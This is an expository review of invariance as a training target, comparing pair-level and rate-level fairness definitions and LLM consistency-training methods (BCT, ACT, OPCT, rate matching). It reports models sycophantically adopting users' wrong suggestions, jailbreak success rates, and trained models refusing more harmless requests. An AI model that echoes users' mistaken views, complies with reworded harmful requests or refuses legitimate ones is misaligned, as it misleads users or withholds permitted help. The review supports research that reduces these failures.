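# Instance-level and distribution-level invariance as training targets

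## Two ways to require that a model ignore something

A machine learning model is invariant to a feature of its input if changing that feature does not change the model's behaviour. Developers often want this. For example, a chatbot should give the same account of the facts whatever the user believes, and a model that screens loan applications should ignore the applicant's race. Ordinary training does not reliably produce such invariances, so researchers train for them directly, using one of two targets. Instance-level invariance requires the model to give the same response to any two inputs that differ only in the unwanted feature. Distribution-level invariance is weaker, requiring only that some chosen behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, occur equally often with and without the feature.

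A user might ask a model which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, (A) nitrogen, (B) oxygen or (C) carbon dioxide, and add "I think the answer is B". The added sentence is the cue, which the model should ignore. The question without the cue is the clean prompt, the question with it is the cued prompt, and the two form a pair. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) built training data from cued prompts like this one, picking the suggested option at random so that the cue carried no information about the right answer.

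A language model has no single fixed answer to either prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible response and then samples one. It therefore helps to treat the model as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. A trait is a yes-or-no property of a response, here "picks B", with $T(y) = 1$ if the response has the property and $T(y) = 0$ if not. The rate is the probability that a response to a given prompt shows the trait:

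$$p(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, T(y)$$

One estimates the rate by sampling many responses and counting. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that picks the suggested option in 5% of its responses to the clean prompt and 40% of its responses to the cued one. The cue raises the rate by 35 percentage points, and training is meant to remove that gap.

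### Which inputs to compare, and what to compare

The phrase "instance-level versus distribution-level" combines two choices. The first is how to compare the inputs. A developer can compare each clean prompt with its own cued partner, or compare all the clean prompts as a group with all the cued prompts. The second is what to compare, which might be the full response, including every word of the reasoning, or one statistic of the response, such as the rate of picking B.

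*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a general objective that separates these choices. The paper uses "consistency training" to mean any training that pushes a model to behave alike across related inputs without supplying correct answers. This training minimises an average of the form $\mathbb{E}[d(f(x), f(x'))]$, where $x$ and $x'$ are two versions of one request, $f$ is whatever is measured in the model (such as its words or internal activations) and $d$ is a measure of distance. The distance is calculated for each pair and then averaged. A comparison of groups instead takes the distance between the two groups' averages, $d(\mathbb{E}[f(x)], \mathbb{E}[f(x')])$, so differences that point in opposite directions can cancel.

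Existing methods mix these choices. The rate-matching method of Imran and colleagues compares pairs, but only by one statistic. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains software agents to use the same tools under different names. Its method has two terms, both of which work on pairs of prompts. The first rescores a single response under both versions of the prompt. The second samples a batch of responses to each version and compares only the batches' average choice of tool.

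A model can also be trained for instance-level invariance but evaluated only for distribution-level invariance. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer each prompt containing a cue with the full text of its own response to the same prompt without the cue, but they scored the result by a difference of averages. Before training, the model gave the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time with the cue, against a baseline of 12.5% without it. Training reduced the first figure to 15.6%. The remaining gap of about three percentage points shows that the cue has little effect on average, but not how much it still changes the model's answers to individual questions.

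### Four conditions, from strict to loose

One can order the possible demands by strength. Write $x$ for a clean prompt and $x'$ for its cued partner.

- Same draw. Collect all the random numbers that the sampler uses into $u$, so that the response is a fixed function $f(x, u)$. The condition is $f(x, u) = f(x', u)$ for every $u$. With the random numbers held fixed, adding the cue does not alter a word.
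- Same distribution. For every pair and every response $y$, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x')$.
- Same rate. For every pair, $p(x) = p(x')$.
- Same average. For a population $P$ of clean prompts and a population $Q$ of cued ones, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}[p(x')]$.

The same-draw and same-distribution conditions are forms of instance-level invariance, since they constrain the whole response on each pair. Because responses are sampled randomly, "the same response" could mean either condition. The same-rate and same-average conditions are forms of distribution-level invariance, even though the same-rate condition also applies to each pair separately.

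Other papers use these terms differently, so a definition's formula is a more reliable guide than its name. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use "almost sure" invariance for equality of outcomes and "distributional" invariance for equality of their probabilities, so their "distributional" can describe what counts here as instance-level. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, call a model counterfactually invariant when only its expected prediction stays the same, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis amounts to the same-rate condition.

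Each condition implies the one below it. If the response is the same for every $u$, each response comes up equally often under the two prompts, so the distributions are equal. If the distributions are equal, so are the rates, because a rate is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that show the trait. This second step requires the trait to mean the same thing for both prompts, as "picks B" does. For "agrees with the user", somebody must first decide which option counts as the user's on the clean prompt, where the user has offered no opinion.

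Equal rates on the two versions of each prompt guarantee equal averages only if adding the cue to clean prompts drawn from $P$ produces cued prompts in the proportions of $Q$. A dataset built from pairs meets this condition, since every question appears once in each version. Logs of real conversations probably do not, because people who volunteer an opinion may well ask different questions from people who don't. Suppose a model ignores the cue completely and picks B at a rate of 0.2 on one question and 0.8 on another. If the two questions are equally common among the clean prompts, the clean average is 0.5. If the 0.8 question makes up three quarters of the cued prompts, the cued average is 0.65, which is 0.15 higher even though the cue has no effect on the model.

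*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), part of the fairness research that first drew the distinction between pairs and groups, shows how large such a gap can get. It considers classifiers whose outcome probabilities for any two people differ by no more than a stated distance between those people. The outcome rates of two groups can then differ by at most the Earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance achievable by matching the members of one group to the members of the other. If no two people are more than distance 1 apart, some classifier reaches this bound. The bound is zero when everyone can be matched with a partner at distance zero.

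None of these implications holds in reverse. A small counterexample, adapted from Fawkes and Evans, shows that the same distribution does not imply the same draw. Suppose a model chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, and the cue reverses which side of the coin means A. The model picks each option half the time with or without the cue, but for any given toss, the cue changes its answer.

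Equal rates do not give equal distributions either, because the trait covers so little of the response. On the question about the atmosphere, a model might have these probabilities:

| | A (correct) | B (suggested) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cued prompt | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The model picks B at the same rate as before, so the same-rate condition holds. The cue has still greatly reduced the model's accuracy by leading it to pick C. The example is contrived, but a developer who tracks only the suggested option would miss the drop in accuracy.

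Tracking more than one trait can close part of this gap. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance at an intermediate level. The conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of the responses should have the same distribution under both prompts, while names and pronouns may differ. Nobody has a general method for extracting those things from free text, so the training methods the paper favours compare scores from a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of responses. The main methods equalise only the mean score, which is a looser condition still. Imran and colleagues note that for a yes-or-no trait, equal rates already mean equal distributions, because the rate determines the whole distribution. Graded scores can have equal means but different distributions. For example, a model that always earns 5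 out of 10 has the same mean as a model that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability.

The last converse, from equal averages back to equal rates, fails through cancellation. Here are the rates of picking the suggested option on two questions:

| | Clean | Cued | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Question 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This model is perfectly invariant to the cue under the same-average condition, even though the cue moves the rate by 0.6 on each pair. Imran and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which adding the cue makes a model switch to the suggested answer on half its questions and away from it on the other half, so every answer changes but the average rate stays the same.

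Imran and colleagues counted switches in both directions for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, and found few switches away from the suggested answer compared with switches towards it. The average is a fair summary when a cue nearly always shifts answers in one direction, as a user's suggestion seems to. Cancellation is a more serious worry for cues with no built-in direction, such as a person's race, which might help on one kind of question and hurt on another.

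### Measuring how far a model falls short

Trained models rarely satisfy any of these equalities exactly, so one needs a measure of the shortfall. For rates a plain difference will do. For whole distributions there are two common choices. The total variation distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

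Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For the clean and cued answers to the question about the atmosphere, it is half of 0.45 + 0 + 0.45, which is 0.45. This is the largest gap in rate that any trait can show. Here, picking C has that gap, since its rate goes from 0.05 to 0.50. A small total variation distance between full responses therefore guarantees a small gap for every trait, including traits the developer never thought to check. Conversely, a gap of 0.6 in a single rate, as in the two-question example, means that the full response distributions are at least 0.6 apart.

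The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, but it has no upper limit and is not symmetric. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the clean answers from the cued ones is about 0.57, and with the roles exchanged it is about 0.88. The second figure is higher because the cued model often picks C, which the clean model almost never does, and the formula gives large values when outcomes are common under $P$ and rare under $Q$. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \geq 2 D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2$, links the two measures. If the KL divergence is 0.02, for example, the rate of any trait differs by at most 0.1 between the two distributions.

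Engineers like the KL divergence because it splits into a term for each token (a word or piece of a word), which a training program can compute as it goes. This works because a language model writes its response one token at a time, and the logarithm of the whole response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

### From a condition to a training signal

Developers mostly adjust a finished language model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with target responses, and training raises the probability of each target given its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the standard form of either method scores one input at a time, whereas invariance is a relation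 between inputs. Developers therefore have to build that relation into the target or the reward.

Supervised fine-tuning can require a model to ignore a cue through the choice of target answer. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method of Chua and colleagues, the model first answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then raises the probability of that answer given the cued prompt. Averaged over the original model's possible answers, the BCT loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the original model's clean distribution from the trained model's cued one. BCT therefore trains the model towards the same-distribution condition, with the original model's clean behaviour as the reference.

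*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps that reference but swaps the roles. The model writes fresh responses to the cued prompt throughout training, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores them token by token. This penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction (0.88 in the example), so it most strongly discourages the model from saying things with the cue that it would hardly ever say without it.

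Reinforcement learning can also aim at a rate alone. Imran and colleagues reward each response $y$ to the cued prompt by

$$r = -\,(p(x') - p(x))\,(T(y) - p(x'))$$

On the first question of the two-question example, the cued rate of 0.8 exceeds the clean rate of 0.2. A response that picks the suggested option earns −0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12 and any other response earns +0.48, so training lowers the cued rate. On the second question the signs reverse, and training raises the cued rate. If the reward used the gap between the two averages instead, it would be zero for every response to both questions, and training would not change the model.

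## The case for matching every pair of prompts

The case for instance-level invariance starts from the fact that decisions are made about individuals. A loan applicant gets one answer, and so does a chatbot user. Knowing that the system's errors cancel out over a large group helps neither of them. Researchers in algorithmic fairness first formalized this point mathematically, and developers of language models later built training methods on a simpler version of it.

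### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues were thinking of a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show each visitor. They worried that members of minority groups would see worse offers. Requiring equal outcomes across groups did not seem enough, since a company can meet that requirement and still treat individuals unfairly.

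Their alternative starts with a function $d(x, y)$ between 0 and 1, which states how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier $M$ is a randomised rule that gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $Mx$ over outcomes. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, for example by total variation. If two applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of getting any particular outcome can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At distance zero, they must have exactly the same chances. The same-distribution condition for prompts is therefore a special case, in which the developer declares each clean prompt and its cued partner to be at distance zero and makes no demand on any other pair.

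A rule that ignores its input and gives everyone the same distribution passes this test, so the condition alone does not pick out a useful classifier. Dwork and colleagues add a loss $L(x, a)$, the cost to the company of giving outcome $a$ to person $x$, and look for the cheapest rule that is still fair:

$$\min_M \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Mx}[L(x, a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y) \text{ for all } x, y$$

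With total variation as $D$, this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly and efficiently. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicant $x$ and reject applicant $y$, who are at distance 0.1. Rejecting $x$ costs the lender 1 and approving $y$ costs 3. Without the constraint, the lender would always approve $x$ and never approve $y$, at no cost. With the constraint, the best rule approves $x$ 10% of the time and never approves $y$, at an expected cost of 0.9. This is a poor result for both the lender and $x$, but the constraint allows no exceptions, however much profit the lender loses.

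The guarantee then depends on $d$, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying this metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to dispute and revision. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, while the company chooses only the loss function. This division reflects distrust of the company, since the guarantee holds whatever the company is trying to achieve.

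The linear program also needs a list of everyone it will classify. If only a sample is available, somebody has to extend the rule to people outside the sample. This problem is extreme for language models, because nobody can list all possible prompts. The training methods below therefore replace the absolute constraint with a penalty on sampled pairs, and rely on the model to generalise.

### Which pairs should match

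Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, found another way to decide who should be treated like whom. They compare each person with the same person in a world where a protected attribute, such as race, had been different. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved background factors $U$. For a person whose protected attribute is $a$ and whose other features are $x$, let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction that the person would receive had the attribute been $a'$. Predictions are counterfactually fair when

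$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a]$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other possible value $a'$ of the attribute. To calculate the right-hand side, one first infers the background factors from what is known about the person. One then sets the attribute to $a'$ and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

The recomputing makes this different from editing one field on a form. Kusner and colleagues describe a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour will overcharge them, even if it never looks at race. Changing the race on the form would not change the price, so a naive test would find nothing wrong. In the counterfactual world, however, the person might have bought a car of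 another colour and paid less. One sure way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect. But the causal equations are themselves strong assumptions.

A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" is much easier to remove than race in a real loan application. Nothing else in the prompt depends on the sentence, so deleting it produces the whole counterfactual, whereas race may also have influenced the address, income and employment history.

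### Penalising a change of score

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the idea to text by swapping single words. Their classifier estimated how likely an internet comment was to be toxic. Before any correction it gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They added a penalty for such differences to the ordinary training loss:

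$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the usual penalty for misclassifying a comment $x$ with label $y$, and $g$ is the classifier's raw score before it is converted into a probability $f$. $\Phi(x)$ is the set of sentences made from $x$ by swapping one identity term for another, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily differences in $g$ are penalized.

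On non-toxic comments from a second forum, penalising the difference between paired outputs with $\lambda = 1$ reduced the average gap in predicted probability between a comment and its swapped versions from 0.140 to 0.007. The classifier still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before. Garg and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, adding the swapped sentences to the training data with the same labels as the originals, but this only reduced the gap to 0.127.

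This experiment has two weaknesses that recur with language models. The first is that the improvement transferred poorly to identity terms held out of training, where the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.084. The second is that some pairs ought to be scored differently. "That's so gay" is plausibly an insult and "That's so straight" is not, and a classifier that scores them alike will miss abuse. With the strongest penalty, the classifier misclassified 83 comments containing identity terms that the original had got right, and corrected only 20 that the original had got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 belonged to asymmetric pairs like this one.

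Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity words nearly alike. Invariance can evidently extend to pairs that nobody meant to match, even when it does not generalize to new words.

### Training on the clean answer

Language models raise the same issue in a different setting. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as a failure of invariance, in which a change in the user's stated preference changes the answer. BCT, which fine-tunes the model to give its clean answer to the cued prompt, is the simplest way to remove it. Its loss is

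$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained, and $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the answer. The sum runs over every token, so the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the final choice.

Chua and colleagues built 10,000 training examples using 64 paraphrases of the cue "I think the answer is B." Half the answers contained chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to keep the model from learning to disregard users altogether. They also trained a control model on its own clean answers to clean prompts, to measure how much of any improvement comes from the extra fine-tuning alone.

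On question sets that the model had not trained on, BCT reduced the cue's effect from 23 percentage points to 3, while the control only got it down to 16. More surprisingly, BCT also helped with cues that never appeared in training. Averaged over eight of them, the effect fell from 43 points to 27, against 38 for the control. The average conceals a wide spread, as these five show:

| Cue absent from training | Before | Control | BCT |
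|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts to be compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |

(For the first and last rows, the figure is how often the model changed its answer.) BCT helped most where the prompt contained something the model could learn to ignore. It barely helped with arguments, perhaps because the model copied flawed steps from them, and it reduced the effect of text order no more than the control did. It also didn't make answers more stable when Chua and colleagues reworded the questions. So training on one cue carries over to others, but it does not teach the model to ignore irrelevant features in general.

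The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. The drop was larger, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on unusual tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model that has learned to discount users' suggestions will presumably do worse when it is told to follow them.

For Chua and colleagues, the most important advantage of BCT is that it needs no correct answers. They reason that a human grader who does not know the right answer may well be convinced by a coherent argument for a wrong one and reward it. They read 971 reasoning samples on exam questions they could not answer themselves, and found coherent arguments leading to the suggested wrong option in 27.2% of the original model's samples and 15.1% after BCT. BCT avoids the grading problem because it only compares the model's responses in two situations.

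### Matching the model's internal state

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked whether training could also match the computation that leads to the response. For each token, a language model keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. If these vectors are the same with and without the cue, the model should respond in the same way.

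They first tested this without training. While the small model Gemma 2 2B read a cued prompt, they overwrote its vectors with those recorded from the clean prompt. The share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer only got it to 65%. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce the clean vectors by itself, through the loss

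$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|\,h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\,\big\|^2$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the model's original parameters, which stay fixed. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Training on every position had proved unstable.

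ACT never trains on a response, so the model can still attend to the cue while generating one. Irpan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why even complete overwriting did not remove all the sycophancy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the network, with one loss on chosen hidden states inside each layer and another on the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

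Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. They trained on question sets in which the user prefers a wrong answer and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. "Older targets" means ordinary fine-tuning on the answers GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for Chua and colleagues.

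| Model | Untrained | Older targets | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, BCT gained about three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Accuracy without the cue changed by less than three points in every case.

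However, the two methods seem to work differently. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the internal vectors for clean and cued prompts further apart, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. A model can apparently learn to give matching answers without matching internal states, so developers cannot assume that training for one will produce the other.

### Refusing the same request in any wording

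A jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. It fits the same scheme, with the plain request as the clean prompt and the refusal as the reference. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the reworded one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

Here BCT was clearly the stronger method. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that look harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set of these and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. ACT lowered these shares less, to 81.4% and 95.2%.

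These two sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, all picked to be confusing, so they are weak evidence about everyday use. The training data also contained no harmless requests, which developers would normally add to prevent this side effect. Still, as with the toxicity classifier, matching some pairs changed the model's behaviour on inputs outside those pairs.

### Why the targets should be fresh

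BCT could in principle use good answers from any source. Irpan and colleagues argue for using the model's own current answers because a fixed dataset can develop what they call specification staleness and capability staleness. In the first, the answers follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. In the second, the answers come from a weaker model, and training on them may make a stronger model less capable. With consistency training, the developer regenerates the targets from the latest model each time, so they reflect its current guidelines and abilities.

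The first half of the argument is true almost by construction, provided the latest model does follow the new guidelines. The evidence for the second half is mixed. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, reduced its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas BCT left it at 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, the older targets came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation back, and did little damage. The model trained on them answered 87.5% of the harmless requests in the second set, compared with 73.1% for BCT, and its MMLU accuracy was only half a point lower. Fresh targets probably matter much more when the alternative is years out of date than when it is recent.

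### Correcting the model's own responses

BCT's targets are fresh when training starts, but they stay fixed while the model changes. The model also practises on text it would write after the clean prompt, although in use it must continue whatever it has begun to write after the cued one. Han and colleagues argue that models trained this way memorise the surface of the examples and generalise poorly. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) is meant to avoid this by working on the responses $y$ that the model being trained, called the student, currently gives to the cued prompt. The frozen copy that sees the clean prompt, called the teacher, scores each token:

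$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose the student assigns the token "B" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher assigns it 0.05. Then $\delta_t$ is the logarithm of 8, about 2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, $\delta_t$ is negative and training makes the token more likely. Summing $\delta_t$ over each response and averaging over many responses gives the KL divergence that OPCT penalises.

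Han and colleagues tested OPCT on sycophancy with three open-weight models, using 14,222 training pairs and 6,000 test pairs. On average, the untrained models chose the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time. BCT-style supervised training reduced this to 11.2%, and OPCT reduced it to 8.1%. OPCT did better than supervised training on all three models.

They also measured how often a model gave the same answer to both members of a pair, which is closer to what instance-level invariance requires. For Qwen3-8B, this share was 84.3% before training, 84.6% after supervised training and 89.5% after OPCT. Supervised training reduced the effect of the user's suggestion from 10.3 to 6.6 percentage points but barely changed the share of matching answers. OPCT reduced the effect to 2.5 points, but about one pair in ten still got two different answers.

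On jailbreaks, both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Han and colleagues then trained an attacker model separately against each defended model. The paper's abstract and main text give conflicting summaries of how BCT fared, so the results for individual models in its appendix are the better guide. They cover 83 harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on:

| Successful attacks (%) | Undefended | BCT | OPCT |
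|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zero for BCT on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training had wrecked the model. This shows up in three tests of general ability: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). Each cell gives the score before training, after BCT and after OPCT:

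| After jailbreak training (%) | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

OPCT usually preserved more ability than BCT, but the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title is an overstatement. Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics under OPCT. The damage from BCT may be due as much to the settings as to the method. In these runs, BCT used a learning rate ten times that of OPCT and went through the data five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues went through theirs once and saw no comparable collapse. After sycophancy training, where both methods made a single pass, OPCT kept gpt-oss-20b within about 7 points of its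 original scores, while BCT lowered them by 15 to 35 points.

OPCT is also slower, since the student must generate new responses throughout training. For sycophancy, the three OPCT runs took about 48 hours and $50 of computing, compared with about 2.5 hours and $9 for six supervised runs. The expense hardly matters at this scale, but it would for a large model with long responses.

### What matching every pair guarantees

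The remaining argument for these methods is that they constrain every pair in the training data. Each pair adds its own non-negative distance to the loss, so opposite shifts cannot cancel. Because BCT and OPCT compare whole responses, the developer also doesn't have to list in advance the ways in which a cue might do harm. (Imran and colleagues object that matching whole responses also constrains whether the model mentions the cue.)

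This is a weaker guarantee than the one Dwork and colleagues had in mind. Their linear program forbids any violation, whereas a training loss only penalises violations, so an optimiser may leave a large difference on a few pairs if it is hard to remove. Pairs outside the training data are protected only to the extent that the model generalises to them, and the results above show that this generalisation occurs but is uneven.

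### When the clean answer is wrong

All of these methods use the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard, and their developers accept that this behaviour must already be good. Irpan and colleagues note that one could otherwise train a model to be consistently unsafe, so they removed the cases where it complied with the plain request. The claim that consistency training needs no labels is therefore only partly true. Nobody has to write correct answers, but a person or another model still has to decide which clean answers are fit to copy, and people have to choose the clean prompts and the cues.

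Han and colleagues state the same limit for OPCT, whose training signal can be no better than the teacher's behaviour. They partly get around this by giving the teacher a better prompt. In one experiment, the teacher saw a relevant safety fact, for example that small children should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only a user's request for a recipe. The student learned to mention such hazards unprompted, even in subject areas absent from training. OPCT beat supervised training on two of three models and matched it on the third. The reference can therefore be a prompt other than the plain one, as long as it brings out the right behaviour.

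BCT sometimes has no clean prompt to work from. Chua and colleagues give the example of a question with several options, which have to appear in some order. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead puts each question to the model in 4 to 15 formats and takes the answer that more than half of them produce. It then trains the model to give that answer in every format, and skips the question if there is no majority.

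Across 11 datasets, the chance that two formats produced the same answer rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. The gain in F1 depended on the majority answer being right. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where the majority answers were least reliable, agreement between formats rose from 85.0% to 87.0% but the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

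## The case for matching only how often a behaviour occurs

Matching behaviour across every pair of inputs requires knowing which inputs form a pair, which is hard when the cue is a person's race or the general feel of a prompt. Matching rates requires less knowledge. The developer picks a behaviour, measures how often it occurs under each condition, and trains the model until the rates agree.

### Measures that need only outcomes

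The simplest group measure in fairness research is statistical parity, which requires a classifier to make favourable decisions equally often for each group. Other group measures compare error rates. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) summarises the views of about fifty experts, who found group measures attractive because they are simple and easy to verify, and because a developer can satisfy them without assuming anything about the data. Individual fairness requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are, and defining one would mean solving a hard problem in fairness.

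Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a similarity metric had prevented anyone from using individual fairness in practice. Ilvento proposed approximating the metric from human judgments, but this requires a judge who knows the field well and has no explicit biases. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) makes the deeper objection that similarity between people is an "essentially contested" concept. If two applicants have the same exam results but one went to a much worse school, some people would call them similar and others would call the one from the worse school stronger, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

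Group measures avoid this dispute, and they also avoid the causal model needed to work out how a person would have fared with a different race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the protected group and the actual outcome. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, these statistics amount to eight probabilities, which an analyst can estimate accurately from a reasonably balanced sample. Their own measure, equalised odds, requires

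$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y] \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $A$ the group and $Y$ the outcome. For a lender, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default. Unlike statistical parity, this always permits a perfectly accurate classifier.

Hardt and colleagues also show how to correct an existing classifier without retraining it. For each combination of group and original decision, the corrected rule approves the applicant with some fixed probability. They use a linear program to find the four probabilities that satisfy equalised odds with the lowest expected loss.

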